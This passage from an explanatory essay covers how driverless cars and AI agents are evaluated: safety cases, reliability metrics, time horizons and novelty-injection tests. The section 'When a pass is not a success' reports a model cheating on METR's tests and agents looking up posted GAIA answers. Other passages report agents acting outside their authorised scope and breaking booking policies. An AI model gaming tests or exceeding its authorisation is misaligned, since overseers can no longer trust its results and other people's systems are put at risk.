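The simplest approach is to claim only that the car can drive itself in certain conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, hours and kinds of weather. These conditions are called its operational design domain. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car drives itself without human backup, but only inside its domain. If the domain is a set of streets when there is no snow, the car's makers have some hope of supporting their claim with evidence. In the terms Freiesleben and Zezulka use for benchmarks,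 the makers narrow the inference until the evidence supports it.

A domain protects people only if the car stays inside it. A car can easily keep to certain streets because it can track its location, but avoiding floods is harder because water can rise after the car sets off. The makers therefore have to show that the car can detect when it is about to leave its domain, an ability that can fail even if the car drives well inside it. Companies also tend to define the domain in terms of a single car. In San Francisco, a condition such as "helpers answer within a minute" would have been just as useful as one about rain. If Waymo had included it, the company would have had to reduce its service as soon as the queue for helpers grew, which is roughly what Koopman recommended.

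Scenario tests produce rare events on purpose, on a test track or in a simulator. They can provide evidence about fatal crashes that ordinary driving would provide only after many people had died. They are stress tests in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, since each checks one stated expectation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one driver or the other. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

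However, simulated crashes are only as realistic as the simulator, and the choice of scenarios also limits what they can show. A collection of fatal human crashes contains the mistakes that humans make. Human drivers don't stop at a dark traffic light to wait for an answer from a call centre, so no archive of their crashes would have included that scenario.

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) is meant to draw attention to such omissions. It covers harm that occurs even though no part is broken, because the system as designed can't handle the situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. San Antonio is an example, since every component of that car worked. The standard divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the domain, and the unknown ones by searching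 for them, for instance with long test drives, random variation in simulators and reports from cars in service. They can't directly measure how many unknown hazards remain, so they have to estimate the number from how often new ones turn up.

Car makers can prepare for the remainder with a safe fallback for when the car can't determine what else to do. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, which usually means the car stops. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition needs a lower limit, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may not have reduced the risk for anyone. He suggests that a car that pauses in moving traffic to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not, could arguably count as level 3, where a human must still be ready to take over.

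Fallbacks work even in situations that nobody has imagined, which makes them more valuable than any single scenario test. But they work only under certain conditions, such as a limited number of cases at once. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but several hundred can keep fire engines out of a district. The clerk who reads the hospital's doubtful letters is also a fallback, and the calculation for the hospital was based on her receiving 100 of them. If she receives 5,000 in a morning, she may not reach the device warnings in time.

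A safety case brings the different kinds of evidence together. It is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a certain use in certain surroundings, with evidence for every step. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020 and of which Koopman is the principal author, lists what such an argument has to address but sets no number of miles and no pass mark. It also requires companies to keep checking, once the product is in use, whether the assumptions behind the argument still hold. For dark traffic lights, part of the argument might look like this:

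| Step | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The car notices that a traffic light is dark | Recorded drives past dark lights |
| It crosses as it would at a four-way stop | Track tests and crossings in small power cuts |
| If it is unsure, it gets an answer within a minute | Response times from ordinary days |
| The same is true when a whole district is dark | A calculation of demand, or a rehearsal with many cars at once |

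Even with excellent support in December 2025, the first three rows would not have shown that the fleet was safe without the fourth. Reynolds makes this point about benchmark inferences, which can each be well supported without together supporting the overall conclusion. Writing the steps down makes a missing one easier to notice.

A safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a missing step. Waymo had one at the time of the power cut, and independent reviewers examine its process. A company's own staff choose which claims its safety case defends, and the company wants to put the car on the road. A reviewer can test the evidence for each step in the document but has to think of the missing steps unaided. I still expect a reviewer to think of the fourth row sooner than someone looking at a crash rate would.

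Regulators are moving in the same direction. The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules has regulated automated lane keeping since 2021. In January 2026 one of its working parties completed a much broader draft regulation for automated driving, which was to go to a vote that June. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from cars in service. The United States relies more on correcting problems after cars are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, intervenes mainly through recalls.

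### Correcting faults as they appear

Many people think it is enough to fix faults as they appear. Hogan expects engineers to solve unusual situations one at a time, much as human drivers learn, so that the taxis improve "recall by recall" until they drive responsibly. If a fault appears on freeways, the company takes its taxis off them until it has repaired the software.

There are good reasons to deploy driverless cars early. A human driver who learns to stay behind a traffic break teaches nobody else, whereas one update changes every car in the fleet. Human drivers would also have had about 55 more serious crashes over the distance the taxis have covered, and Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing slightly better drivers early prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. The evidence on the other side includes an empty taxi caught in a flood, some alarming drives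 through work zones, and a night when the taxis caused serious problems for San Francisco's emergency services. Anyone who counts only injuries should probably want more Waymo taxis on city streets.

The approach depends on repairs that work, but the repair for work zones did not, although it may well have seemed to until November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Each repair therefore needs its own evidence. By the rule of three, to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed work zones, a company has to drive them past 3,000 without an entry. A large fleet with specialists at the wheel, as in Waymo's continuing freeway tests, could do this fairly quickly, provided that the work zones differ enough from each other.

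Narrowing the domain also has limits. Waymo can take its cars off freeways, but not off every street where a police officer might step into the road to direct traffic. A city can sometimes identify places to avoid in advance. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that San Francisco now uses digital fences to keep robotaxis away from large events, and that the mayor's office considers robotaxis good in ordinary conditions and unreliable in unusual ones. But a city can't predict where a fire will start or a water main will burst. A company may also widen the domain by adding cars even as it narrows it in another respect, as the power cut showed.

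Learning from failures is reasonable when the first failure does little harm, as when a taxi enters an empty work zone. After the power cut, Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. A recall afterwards would be little use in that case. The company has to work out beforehand how many helpers it needs, rehearse with the phone network switched off, and show that the cars can clear the road without advice.

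Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo, California's DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo can collect enough examples of the first two, but nobody has a list of the other situations, so Waymo can't tell whether it has covered them.

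## What does a success rate leave out when a software agent acts on its own?

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web, running code or changing a database record, then receives the result and chooses the next action, until it marks the task as finished. Software called a scaffold supplies the tools and carries out the actions. An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that end with the required result.

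Suppose the hospital that uses a model to route letters now wants an agent to rebook appointments. A misrouted letter sits in the wrong department until somebody notices, but a wrong booking takes effect at once. The agent may have cancelled one patient's scan and promised the slot to another before anyone looks. The manager therefore needs to know what happens when the agent fails, as well as how often it fails.

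Success rates usually depend only on the final result. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, a second program plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the final database matches a target. An agent that does nothing therefore succeeds whenever the database should stay unchanged. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline tasks. In another study he cites, success rates on τ-bench's shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

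### Two agents that both score 80%

Two booking agents could both have a success rate of 80% but fail on different bookings. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every kind of booking. Agent B always fails on the 20% of bookings that are for patients who need an interpreter, and always succeeds on the rest.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tell such agents apart by running each task several times. If p is the share of successful runs on one task and T the number of tasks, outcome consistency is

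C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

with the sum running over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and then equals 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is the same as (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed.

For Agent A, every task contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. For Agent B, every task contributes 1, because always failing is as consistent as always succeeding.

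| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Tasks passed at least once in eight runs | almost 100% | 80% |
| Tasks passed in all eight runs | 17% | 80% |

Researchers call the last two measures pass@8 and pass^8. For Agent A on a given task, pass@8 is 1 − 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.999997, while pass^8 is 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17. A company that reports only pass@8 can therefore make Agent A look almost perfect. The Working Prototype's *build for reliability* criticises laboratories for reporting pass@k but hardly ever pass^k, and cites an early τ-bench result in which even the best agents succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

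The manager can plan around Agent B's errors. Of 100 bookings a day, she gives the 20 that need an interpreter to a clerk and leaves the other 80 to the agent. Agent A also gets about 20 wrong, but they could be any of the 100, so the clerk has to check every one.

This advantage exists only if the manager can recognise the bookings that Agent B can't do. If she has never tried a booking of that kind and sees no pattern in the failures, she faces a 20% risk with either agent. Agent A can be the better choice if checking takes little effort and a failed attempt does no harm. If a program reliably detects wrong bookings and restarts them, Agent A eventually completes every booking, with an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts each, while Agent B never completes the 20 that need an interpreter.

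### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems whose failures can kill people. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into measures for agents.

Besides producing consistent outcomes, an agent should take similar steps each time, so that people can audit it, and use similar amounts of time and money. The same request might use 1,000 tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) one day and 50,000 the next. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, steps and resources.

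Robustness compares the success rate in changed conditions with the ordinary one:

Robustness = min(changed success rate / ordinary success rate, 1)

The changes are reworded instructions, faults in the agent's tools, and new formats for the data it receives. All of them are anticipated variation.

Predictability concerns whether the agent can tell when it has failed. After each task the researchers ask for its confidence c, between 0 and 1, and compare this with the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

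Predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Safety, in the narrow sense used here, depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare catastrophes.

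The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They also used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, calculations or files, and that people typically answer with over 90% accuracy. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible, so the agents may have been more consistent than they would be under normal settings.

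### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The table gives combined results from both benchmarks for five of the 15 agents.

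| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Telling successes from failures | Robustness to rewording | Tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 94% |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 98% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 67% |

Across all 15 agents, the correlation between success rate and overall reliability is about 0.92, so more accurate agents tend to be more reliable by this measure. Reliability rises slowly partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the total, has little room to improve. Even the least robust agent scores 0.84 for it.

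The test with faulty tools was also milder than it sounds. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to their pseudocode, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) returned an error to the agent, so it is not surprising that most agents coped.

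Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the least and the most accurate agent, and some of this follows from accuracy alone. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84, even though its confidence is the same for the tasks it failed as for those it completed. The three most accurate agents had success rates of 79% to 80% but scored only 0.80 or 0.81, lower than if they had reported their average success rate every time.

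Two of the separate measures give stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion. The fourth column of the table is an AUC, as for the pneumonia models, and measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The agent with the highest success rate scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, so a hospital that asked it which of its bookings to check would learn almost nothing. The agent with a 74.6% success rate scored 0.75, and might well be more useful to a manager with only one clerk to check bookings.

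The other measure is outcome consistency on GAIA. In the classification tasks of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, models that scored higher also answered more consistently, but Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* shows two agents with the same outcome consistency, 0.70, and success rates of 34.7% and 71.5%. The weaker agent's consistency could come partly from failing the same tasks every time, but the stronger agent's higher success rate evidently did not make it dependable. With five runs per task, a split of four to one scores 0.36 and a split of three to two scores 0.04, so an average of 0.70 means that between 31% and 47% of the tasks ended differently on different runs.

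Measuring consistency from five runs also makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. On average the measured value is C + (1 − C)/5, so Agent A would get about 0.49 instead of 0.36. An earlier version of the study understated consistency because an error in its formula gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all end alike, including those with four successes in five. The researchers corrected the error after outside readers noticed it.

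Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability guarantees reliability only if an agent never fails. Below that level, two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much a buyer loses by comparing only success rates when the agents on offer differ widely in accuracy. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each.

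An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work before it takes effect. A programmer who reads every suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate one that fails unpredictably a tenth of the time. If an agent issues refunds overnight with the same failure rate, nobody is there to catch its mistakes before the refunds go out.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

A success rate also depends on how difficult the tasks are. To put easy and difficult tasks on one scale, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. This is the basis of METR's time horizon. They used 170 tasks, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to software projects of many hours, and timed more than 800 human attempts. For each agent they then fitted the curve

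P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It refers to the human's working time. The agent itself is usually several times faster on tasks it completes.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models, the length of task they complete half the time, doubled about every seven months. Their 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate but was four to six times shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours might therefore have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. On the same curve of success rate against task length, its 99% horizon would be about 35 seconds.

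The last figure is an extrapolation that nobody has measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. That may be right, but a company that needs 99% reliability can't infer the 99% horizon from a chart of 50% horizons, because it would have to rely on the curve where there are hardly any data.

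The horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is more like A or B. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks was therefore at least 0.67, whereas an agent with a 50% chance on every task would have a consistency of 0. Someone who knew which tasks were in each third could plan around GPT-5 fairly well, but they couldn't tell the tasks apart by how long they take people, since that is much the same for all of them.

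### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. To learn how far results from such tasks apply to ordinary work, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. The researchers also read through failed attempts and found that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information without being told to.

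However, agents improved on the messier tasks at about the same rate as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. This is fair evidence that progress was not confined to tidy problems. But even the messier tasks had automatic scores, so the study provides little evidence about work that no program can mark. METR's comparisons of test results with maintainers' reviews suggest a large difference between automatic scores and human judgement.

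How long a job takes a person also depends on how well they know the code. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A job that takes a contractor two hours could take a maintainer seven to 24 minutes. A firm that used the contractor's time to estimate how much of an experienced employee's day an agent could take over would greatly overestimate it.

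*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

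In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI to argue that agents in real work manage much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. He writes that the length of task agents could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Records of actual work are the right kind of evidence for this question, but the companies decide what to release, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not published similarly detailed data. Five months is also a short period from which to judge a trend.

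### When a pass is not a success

Every measure so far assumes that evaluators can tell a success from a failure. That assumption was in doubt for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) reported on in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

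The estimated 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose that in 100 attempts an agent succeeds without cheating in 40, fails without cheating in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. This choice had a much larger effect for GPT-5.6 Sol because the cheating affected the longest tasks, which most affect a long horizon. Without the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several of those tasks, and the upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more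 than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results OpenAI supplied to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

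I think METR's standard method is right for someone who wants working software, because a program that only fools the tests is useless to them. But the method can underestimate what the model is able to do, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly without the shortcut. Someone worried about misuse would also want to know whether it could have. METR adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so the number of cheating attempts partly depends on how the evaluators set up the test.

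The Princeton researchers found a less dramatic case while preparing the final version of their own study. Agents could reach the correct answers to GAIA questions, and many had gone straight to websites where the answers were posted. GAIA checks only whether the answer is correct, not how the agent found it, so these attempts had counted as successes. The researchers closed the gaps they had found and blocked the common sites.

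### Expectations outside the score

During tests in 2026, agents acted outside their authorised scope on real systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents that year. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

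The success rate on a security exercise is the share of attempts in which an agent reaches the goal. It doesn't measure whether the agent leaves other people's systems alone, though everyone involved expects that too. An agent that goes out of bounds can score as well as one that doesn't, or better if going out of bounds makes the goal easier to reach.

Rabanser and colleagues tried to write such expectations down in their safety measure. On τ-bench, a language model reads the record of each conversation and checks whether the agent changed a booking without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, failed to verify the customer's identity, or let the customer talk it out of a company policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation.

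This is better than a success rate alone, but it is still too coarse for the worst cases. The measure gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one with high-severity violations in 1% of them. The letter that warned of a faulty implant mattered 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, but on this scale no violation can count more than four times as much as the mildest. Rabanser and colleagues treat a worse safety result as a reason not to use an agent, whatever its other scores, so higher accuracy can't make up for it. But a buyer would still have to look at severe violations separately to tell those two agents apart.

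The test also has very few trials, since five runs of 26 tasks make 130. By the rule of three, an agent that broke no rules in those trials could still break a rule in up to 2.3% of cases. The true limit is higher because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. At the hospital, which rebooks 100 appointments a day, a 2.3% rate would mean about two violations daily.

The manager can withhold permission for the most harmful actions instead of estimating how often the agent will take them. If the agent can propose to cancel a scan but only a clerk can confirm it, a wrong proposal wastes some of the clerk's time, but the patient keeps the appointment. The manager then has to test whether the restriction holds when the agent tries to act without the clerk, separately from testing whether it can book appointments.

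## How is adaptation to an unannounced change measured?

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's booking software changes the unit for appointment lengths from quarter-hours to minutes overnight. The agent used to enter 2 for a half-hour scan, but 2 now means two minutes. Nobody has told the agent, and its success rate from last month doesn't predict how well it will do today. To cope, it needs what Chollet calls adaptation.

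Researchers measure adaptation by novelty injection. They change the rules, objects or goals of an environment without telling the system or its makers, then compare the system's results before and after the change.

### Separating the people who make the change from the people who make the agent

The usual method comes from SAIL-ON, a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the American Department of Defense. In DARPA's announcement (2019), programme manager Ted Senator asked people to imagine the rules of chess changing in the middle of a game. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticises earlier tests in which the researchers who developed a solution also created the novelty, and so were unlikely to be surprised by it.

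DARPA therefore had some teams build environments and software that makes hidden changes to them, while other teams built agents that had to detect a change, characterize it (work out what was different) and accommodate it (keep doing well). A government team checked the agents independently. The teams building the environments had to make changes that neither the agents nor their developers could easily predict. DARPA also wanted each agent to face several environments, so that a team could not succeed by knowing one game very well.

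The programme defines novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions, so the same change can be novel for one agent and not for another. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an environment whose layout flips. An agent that assumes a fixed layout has to adapt, but one that finds its way by measuring distances may not be affected. If an agent does well after a change, evaluators therefore have to check whether it adapted or never relied on what changed.

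### Eight levels of novelty

A working group in the programme sorted possible changes into eight levels. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) sets out these levels. Most of the examples in the table come from *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a test based on Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The rest come from Monopoly and from *NovelGym*, in which an agent gathers materials to craft a pogo stick.

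| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | A new class of property in Monopoly, or a fence around the oak logs in the crafting game |
| Agents | Other actors with goals | A fan appears and blows objects to the right |
| Actions | What other actors do | A rising air current becomes stronger |
| Relations | How things stand to each other | The slingshot moves from the left side to the right |
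| Interactions | How things affect each other | Round wooden objects become magnetic |
| Rules | Constraints on everything | Gravity pulls upwards |
| Goals | What other actors want | The air current pushes objects down instead of up |
| Events | Series of changes that no actor causes | A storm begins after the first bird dies |

Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, caution that changes at higher levels are not necessarily harder to detect or accommodate, and that some changes fit more than one level. For example, Gamage and colleagues count the air current as an actor, but to the player its new goal looks much like a change in the weather. Chadwick and colleagues add that the tested agent's own goal should stay the same, because changing it would defeat the purpose of the experiment. SAIL-ON therefore tests how well an agent adapts while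 its goal stays fixed.

### Noticing the change

In a typical trial, an agent does a series of ordinary tasks. At a random point the changed tasks begin, and they continue until the end. Gamage and colleagues count a trial as correctly detected if the agent reports no change during the ordinary tasks and at least one afterwards:

Correct detection = trials with no false alarm and at least one true alarm / all trials

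This condition is strict. An agent with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each ordinary task completes 20 such tasks without a false alarm in only about 36% of trials (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Its detection score therefore can't exceed about 36%, even if it notices every real change.

The detection delay is the average number of changed tasks up to and including the one where the agent reports the change, so the best possible value is 1. At the hospital, a delay of eight tasks could mean that eight patients get two-minute scans.

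Detection delay is measured only on trials where the agent correctly detects the change, so an agent that misses most changes can still have a short delay. A simple Angry Birds program called Pig Shooter needed about five tasks on average to detect a change, compared with eight for a more sophisticated program called Datalab. But Pig Shooter correctly detected only about 15% of the changes, while Datalab detected 45%.

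The detection score can also mislead. Each *NovPhy* trial for programs has between one and 40 ordinary tasks, followed by 40 changed ones. A program that ignored the game and always reported a change on task 41 would be right in every trial. Only its average delay, about 20 tasks if all starting points are equally likely, would reveal the problem. Evaluators could catch such a program by adding trials in which nothing changes. These trials would also better resemble an ordinary week at a hospital.

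### Performing well after the change

SAIL-ON's measure of how well an agent copes is its novelty reaction performance:

Reaction = agent's win rate after the change / baseline agent's win rate before the change

Suppose a baseline agent wins 60% of its games under the normal rules. The table compares two invented agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before the change | 72% | 80% |
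| Win rate after the change | 45% | 30% |
| Novelty reaction performance | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Share of its own win rate kept | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Agent B has the better ordinary score but does worse than Agent A after the change. Both reaction scores have the same denominator, so they rank the agents in the same order as the win rates after the change. Dividing by the baseline makes it easier to compare results across games of different difficulty, but it doesn't measure how far an agent's own win rate falls. A third agent that fell from 50% to 42% would keep 84% of its own win rate, more than either of the others, but its reaction score would be 0.70, and A would still be the better player after the change.

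A buyer also has to consider how often the changed conditions apply. If they make up a share s of all games, A wins 72 − 27s per cent and B wins 80 − 50s per cent, so B wins more games overall when s is below 8/23, or about 35%. A company whose engineers repair the agent within days of every change could reasonably prefer B, unless losses during those days are especially damaging.

Neither the reaction score nor the share kept shows how quickly an agent recovers. Goel and colleagues propose five measures that together describe the whole course of adaptation. The table uses them to compare two agents after the crafting game is changed so that trees can be felled only with an axe. One agent follows a plan and starts learning when a step fails. The other learned the whole task by trial and error and continues to learn that way.

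| Measure | Planning agent | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the change | 100% | 100% |
| Immediate loss | 69 points | 100 points |
| Steps needed to adapt | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| Success rate after adapting | 100% | 97% |
| Extra steps per pogo stick after adapting | 117 | 63 |

The formula and the results in *NovelGym* have opposite signs for the last measure. It is more plausible to read the measure as "extra steps", since fetching an axe takes time.

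The planning agent recovers sooner but loses more speed, so the ranking depends on the measure. The same was true when a fence enclosed the oak logs and when the trader would deal only at a distance. When the crafting table caught fire, the planning agent did worse on both measures. It needed 252,000 steps to adapt, compared with 127,200 for the learning agent. *NovelGym* nevertheless states in its text that planning agents adapted faster to every novelty. The times also vary a lot between runs.

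Another change made the task easier by adding a chest that contained everything needed for the pogo stick. The planning agent never reacted to the chest because none of its steps had failed. An agent built this way would also miss the change in the hospital's booking software, because the software accepts the 2 without an error message, so no step fails.

All these recoveries are far too slow for most practical uses. At one step per second, 68,160 steps would take a robot about 19 hours, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that robots rarely get to practise that much.

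### Monopoly with hidden changes

In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues describe how their Monopoly agent performed in the programme. An independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games against three baseline agents. In one game of each trial, the evaluator introduced a change that lasted for the rest of the trial. Some changes added new classes of property or action, some altered attributes such as rents and mortgage rates, and others rearranged the properties on the board or their colour sets. The agent's developers did not know which changes to expect.

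| Change | Correctly detected | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| New classes, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| New classes, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attributes, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attributes, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Arrangement, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent stayed ahead of its competitors after eight of the nine kinds of change the evaluator tested. The exception was the hard new classes, where it won little more than the 25% of games expected among four equal players. This resembles the reversal between A and B, but it may not involve the same two agents, because the best competitor could be a different team in each row.

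The agent won more often after some changes than before them, so those changes evidently made the game easier for it. The win rate after a change therefore depends on how difficult the new game is as well as how well the agent adapts. Detecting a change also did not reliably predict winning. The agent correctly detected fewer than a third of the hard rearrangements but still won 82% of the games that followed.

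The agent's design helps to explain this. It values each move with a formula that contains rents, dice probabilities and other quantities, and it updates these from what it observes in the game, so a changed rent needs no special response. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues knew that something would change, but not which quantity, and they built the agent around quantities that might. Many of the changes were therefore closer to anticipated variation than to an unplanned situation. A new kind of action is harder to prepare for, because the formula may have no term for it.

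### Angry Birds with upside-down gravity

Gamage and colleagues tested 11 programs and 47 people who were not experienced players on the eight changes to Angry Birds. They applied each change to five kinds of task, such as rolling a ball to a target. The table shows average success rates in the later part of the changed tasks, after players had some time to adapt.

| Change | People | Best program |
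|---|---|---|
| New colour of pig or block | 95% | 80% |
| Fan | 85% | 73% |
| Stronger air current | 78% | 63% |
| Magnetic objects | 69% | 75% |
| Slingshot on the other side | 97% | 0% |
| Gravity pulls upwards | 92% | 3% |
| Air current pushes down | 78% | 54% |
| Storm | 76% | 29% |

People correctly detected 96% of the changes, usually on the first changed task, and adapted quickly. The moved slingshot was the easiest change for them, but no program passed any task with it. The adaptive programs aimed with a ready-made tool that calculates a bird's flight under normal conditions, and they had no way to correct the tool. With gravity reversed, the best of the 11 programs was one that shoots at random. These failures mostly show the effect of a fixed assumption in one component, and provide little evidence about how well the rest of each program can learn.

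The conditions favoured the programs, which had 40 changed tasks in each trial while people had only four. The researchers also told the learning programs when the change began. With magnetic objects, two programs eventually did better than people, but they had not caught up by the fourth task. All the programs are several years old, and none used a language model.

### Language-model agents in changed software

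*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. For each task, an automated procedure first finds a successful solution and lists the assumptions the solution depends on, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. The procedure then makes one of these assumptions false, for example by making the folder read-only, and leaves the instructions and scoring unchanged. It keeps the changed task only if the original solution fails and a revised one works.

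The table gives success rates on two sets of tasks. The averages include two more models.

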